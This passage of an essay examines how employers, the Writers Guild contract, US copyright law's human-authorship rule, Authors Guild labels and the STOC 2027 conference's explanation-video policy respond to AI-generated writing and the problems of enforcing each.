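Cui and colleagues found no change in how many people employers hired or how much they paid them, but the data end five months after the tool's launch, so slower effects might not show up. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so some of the change in employers' behaviour may come from chatbots in general. Which tool was responsible matters little for the question of what happens when polished writing becomes easy to produce.

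Most people sent the AI's letter with little or no editing. People were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing a letter than they usually did. This may be because human revision still helps, or because people put more effort into applying for jobs that suit them.

### The Hollywood writers' contract

Employers on Freelancer.com could adjust by themselves, while screenwriters have used a contract to limit AI's effect on their pay and credit. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for US film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Henerson (2026) writes in the guild's magazine that studios were already looking for ways to give more work to fewer writers, and that AI threatened to make this easier.

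The contract that ended the strike limits the use of AI but does not ban it, despite Showbiz411's headline, *A.I. Banned*. Under the contract, AI can't be the writer of a script, and AI text doesn't count as source material. Writers can use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't make them use it. It must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

The rule about source material matters most for pay. Without it, a studio could have a chatbot produce a rough script, hire a writer to fix it, pay the lower fee for a rewrite, and give the writer only part of the credit. Under the contract, the AI script doesn't count as source material, so the studio has to pay and credit the writer as if no earlier script existed. Studios can still generate drafts, but they save much less money that way.

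Writers Guild of America members approved a new contract on 24 April 2026 (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). It runs until 1 May 2030 and, according to the guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, keeps all the AI protections from 2023. The contract also requires companies to notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. This right is fairly weak, because a company can hold the discussion and still refuse to pay.

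The AI rules protect writers' pay and credit for each script, but they don't require studios to order more scripts. According to the guild's summary, a contraction in the industry has already reduced the number of jobs. Minimum staffing rules address that problem more directly by requiring companies to employ two writers besides the showrunner during production of some series. From 2027, this requirement will apply to more pay-television and streaming shows.

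The contract is easier to enforce than most rules about AI because it covers a limited number of companies, the guild knows who they are, and an arbitrator can settle disputes. But either side could still hide its use of AI. A producer could pass off a chatbot's plot notes as their own, and a writer could secretly draft a scene with AI. Someone who writes blog posts through Upwork has no such contract, and a client can replace a writer who refuses to use AI.

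### Copyright and human authorship

US copyright law applies to everyone who writes, and it requires a human author. It lets people publish AI text but gives them no right to stop others from copying it.

In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers works, explained how it applies the requirement for a human author. Its report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), concludes that using AI "to assist rather than stand in for human creativity" doesn't affect protection, which is close to the view that AI should supplement writers. Copyright doesn't protect material that AI generates entirely by itself, or material over which a person had too little control. With current technology, prompts alone don't give enough control. A person's own writing keeps its protection if it remains recognisable in the AI's output, and the Office judges mixed works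 case by case.

A federal appeals court has confirmed that copyright requires a work to have a human author to begin with, as the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* explains. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture made by his program, naming the program as its author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026).

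Thaler's case didn't settle how much a person has to contribute, but Jason Allen's might. Allen won an art contest at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made by giving the image generator Midjourney a series of prompts, and he sued when the Office refused to register it. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Copyrighting AI and Art* sets out the arguments. Allen says that photographers own their pictures even when chance plays a part, so the Office is holding AI users to a stricter standard. The government replies that his prompts were only ideas and that Midjourney determined how they were expressed. It also says he could have registered his own Photoshop edits if he had given up any claim to the rest, which he declined to do.

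The disagreement resembles the one about Chiang's argument from choices. Allen thinks choosing among many results is a creative act, while the government thinks the choices that matter are in the picture itself. The case was still undecided at the end of May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement* (2026). A ruling for Allen could strengthen the copyright claims of people who direct AI writing through long exchanges.

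The Office's current approach seems to leave authors like Coral Hart with only partial copyright protection. Her outlines and her proofreader's rewriting may qualify, but the many sentences that AI wrote may not, and a rival might be free to reuse them. The Cleveland newspaper could have a similar problem. Copyright doesn't cover the facts its reporters gather, and it may not cover sentences that a model wrote from their notes, although it would cover any original phrasing kept from the notes.

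A man who writes an essay about his father's garage would own the copyright even if a chatbot corrected his grammar. He probably wouldn't own it if the chatbot wrote the essay from a one-line request, but he might not care, since he doesn't plan to sell it. A company wouldn't care much about owning the copyright to its refund policy either. The human-authorship rule therefore mainly discourages publishers, film studios and others who hope to sell copies from replacing writers completely.

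Copyright's human authorship rule protects writers' credit better than their income. A novelist can use copyright to stop someone from selling copies of a novel, but not to stop many people from publishing different novels with AI. The rule is also hard to enforce, because the Copyright Office depends largely on applicants to say which parts AI wrote. Whether AI wrote any of a text may come up only if the author sues someone for copying it. The person accused then has a strong reason to look for AI in the text, and chat logs could become evidence.

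### Labels for human-written books

In January 2025, the Authors Guild launched a voluntary label called "Human Authored" that helps readers who prefer human writing find it. Authors declare that a person wrote the text, apart from minor uses of AI such as spelling correction, and can then put the guild's mark on the book. The rules allow AI for research and brainstorming, so a book with the mark may contain ideas that came from AI.

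Labels identifying human-written books may become more useful as AI books become more common. Readers could assume a book had a human author when nearly every book did, but more than half of new e-books on Amazon now contain some AI text. Labels could also protect authors' income if readers were willing to pay more for human writing, although in Abel and Johnson's experiment they weren't.

Human-authorship labels have the same weakness as the tailored cover letters. Ticking a box takes no effort, so a label is informative only if dishonest authors expect to be caught and punished. The Authors Guild owns its mark and can take action against anyone who misuses it, but it must first prove that AI wrote the book. Detection software makes mistakes, and the model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on authors' books nearly always got past it. A stricter scheme could require dated drafts or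 recordings of writing sessions, which would make lying harder but subject honest authors to a good deal of surveillance.

Even without labels, some users of the book site Goodreads keep lists of books that they feel certain AI wrote, as Reimers and Waldfogel note. Since readers in several experiments couldn't tell AI stories from human ones, these lists probably include some books that people wrote. A label lets their authors answer the accusation in advance, but it may also cast suspicion on authors who write every word themselves and never apply for one.

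### Explaining a paper on video

STOC, a theoretical computer science conference whose papers help researchers get jobs, has tried a different kind of rule. Authors may use AI as much as they like, but they must explain the result. The organisers say in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each paper must therefore come with a video in which one of its authors explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names.

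The rule requires authors to understand their paper, which neither copyright nor a label does. An author could satisfy it with a paper that AI wrote entirely, as long as they had studied it well enough to explain it. But someone who typed every word without following a co-author's proof might struggle. The rule is one way to put into practice the idea that a person must answer for a text.

The organisers can easily check that a video exists, but it is harder to check that the speaker understands the paper, because an author could read out a script written by a chatbot. An expert might notice, and putting their name to a public video gives authors some reason not to try, but a few live questions would be a much better test. The organisers also have a lot to watch. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had reached 1,665 in November 2026. If each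 video lasted 20 minutes, watching them all once would take 555 hours.

Employers may need a similar test. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) how a group of theory professors urged hiring committees to consider at most three papers a candidate had written since July 2026, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. On Freelancer.com, employers who could no longer learn much from a letter relied more on reviews of past work. Questioning candidates in person also works for those with no past work to show, but it takes about an hour per candidate, which is too long for a client with 51 applications for a small job.
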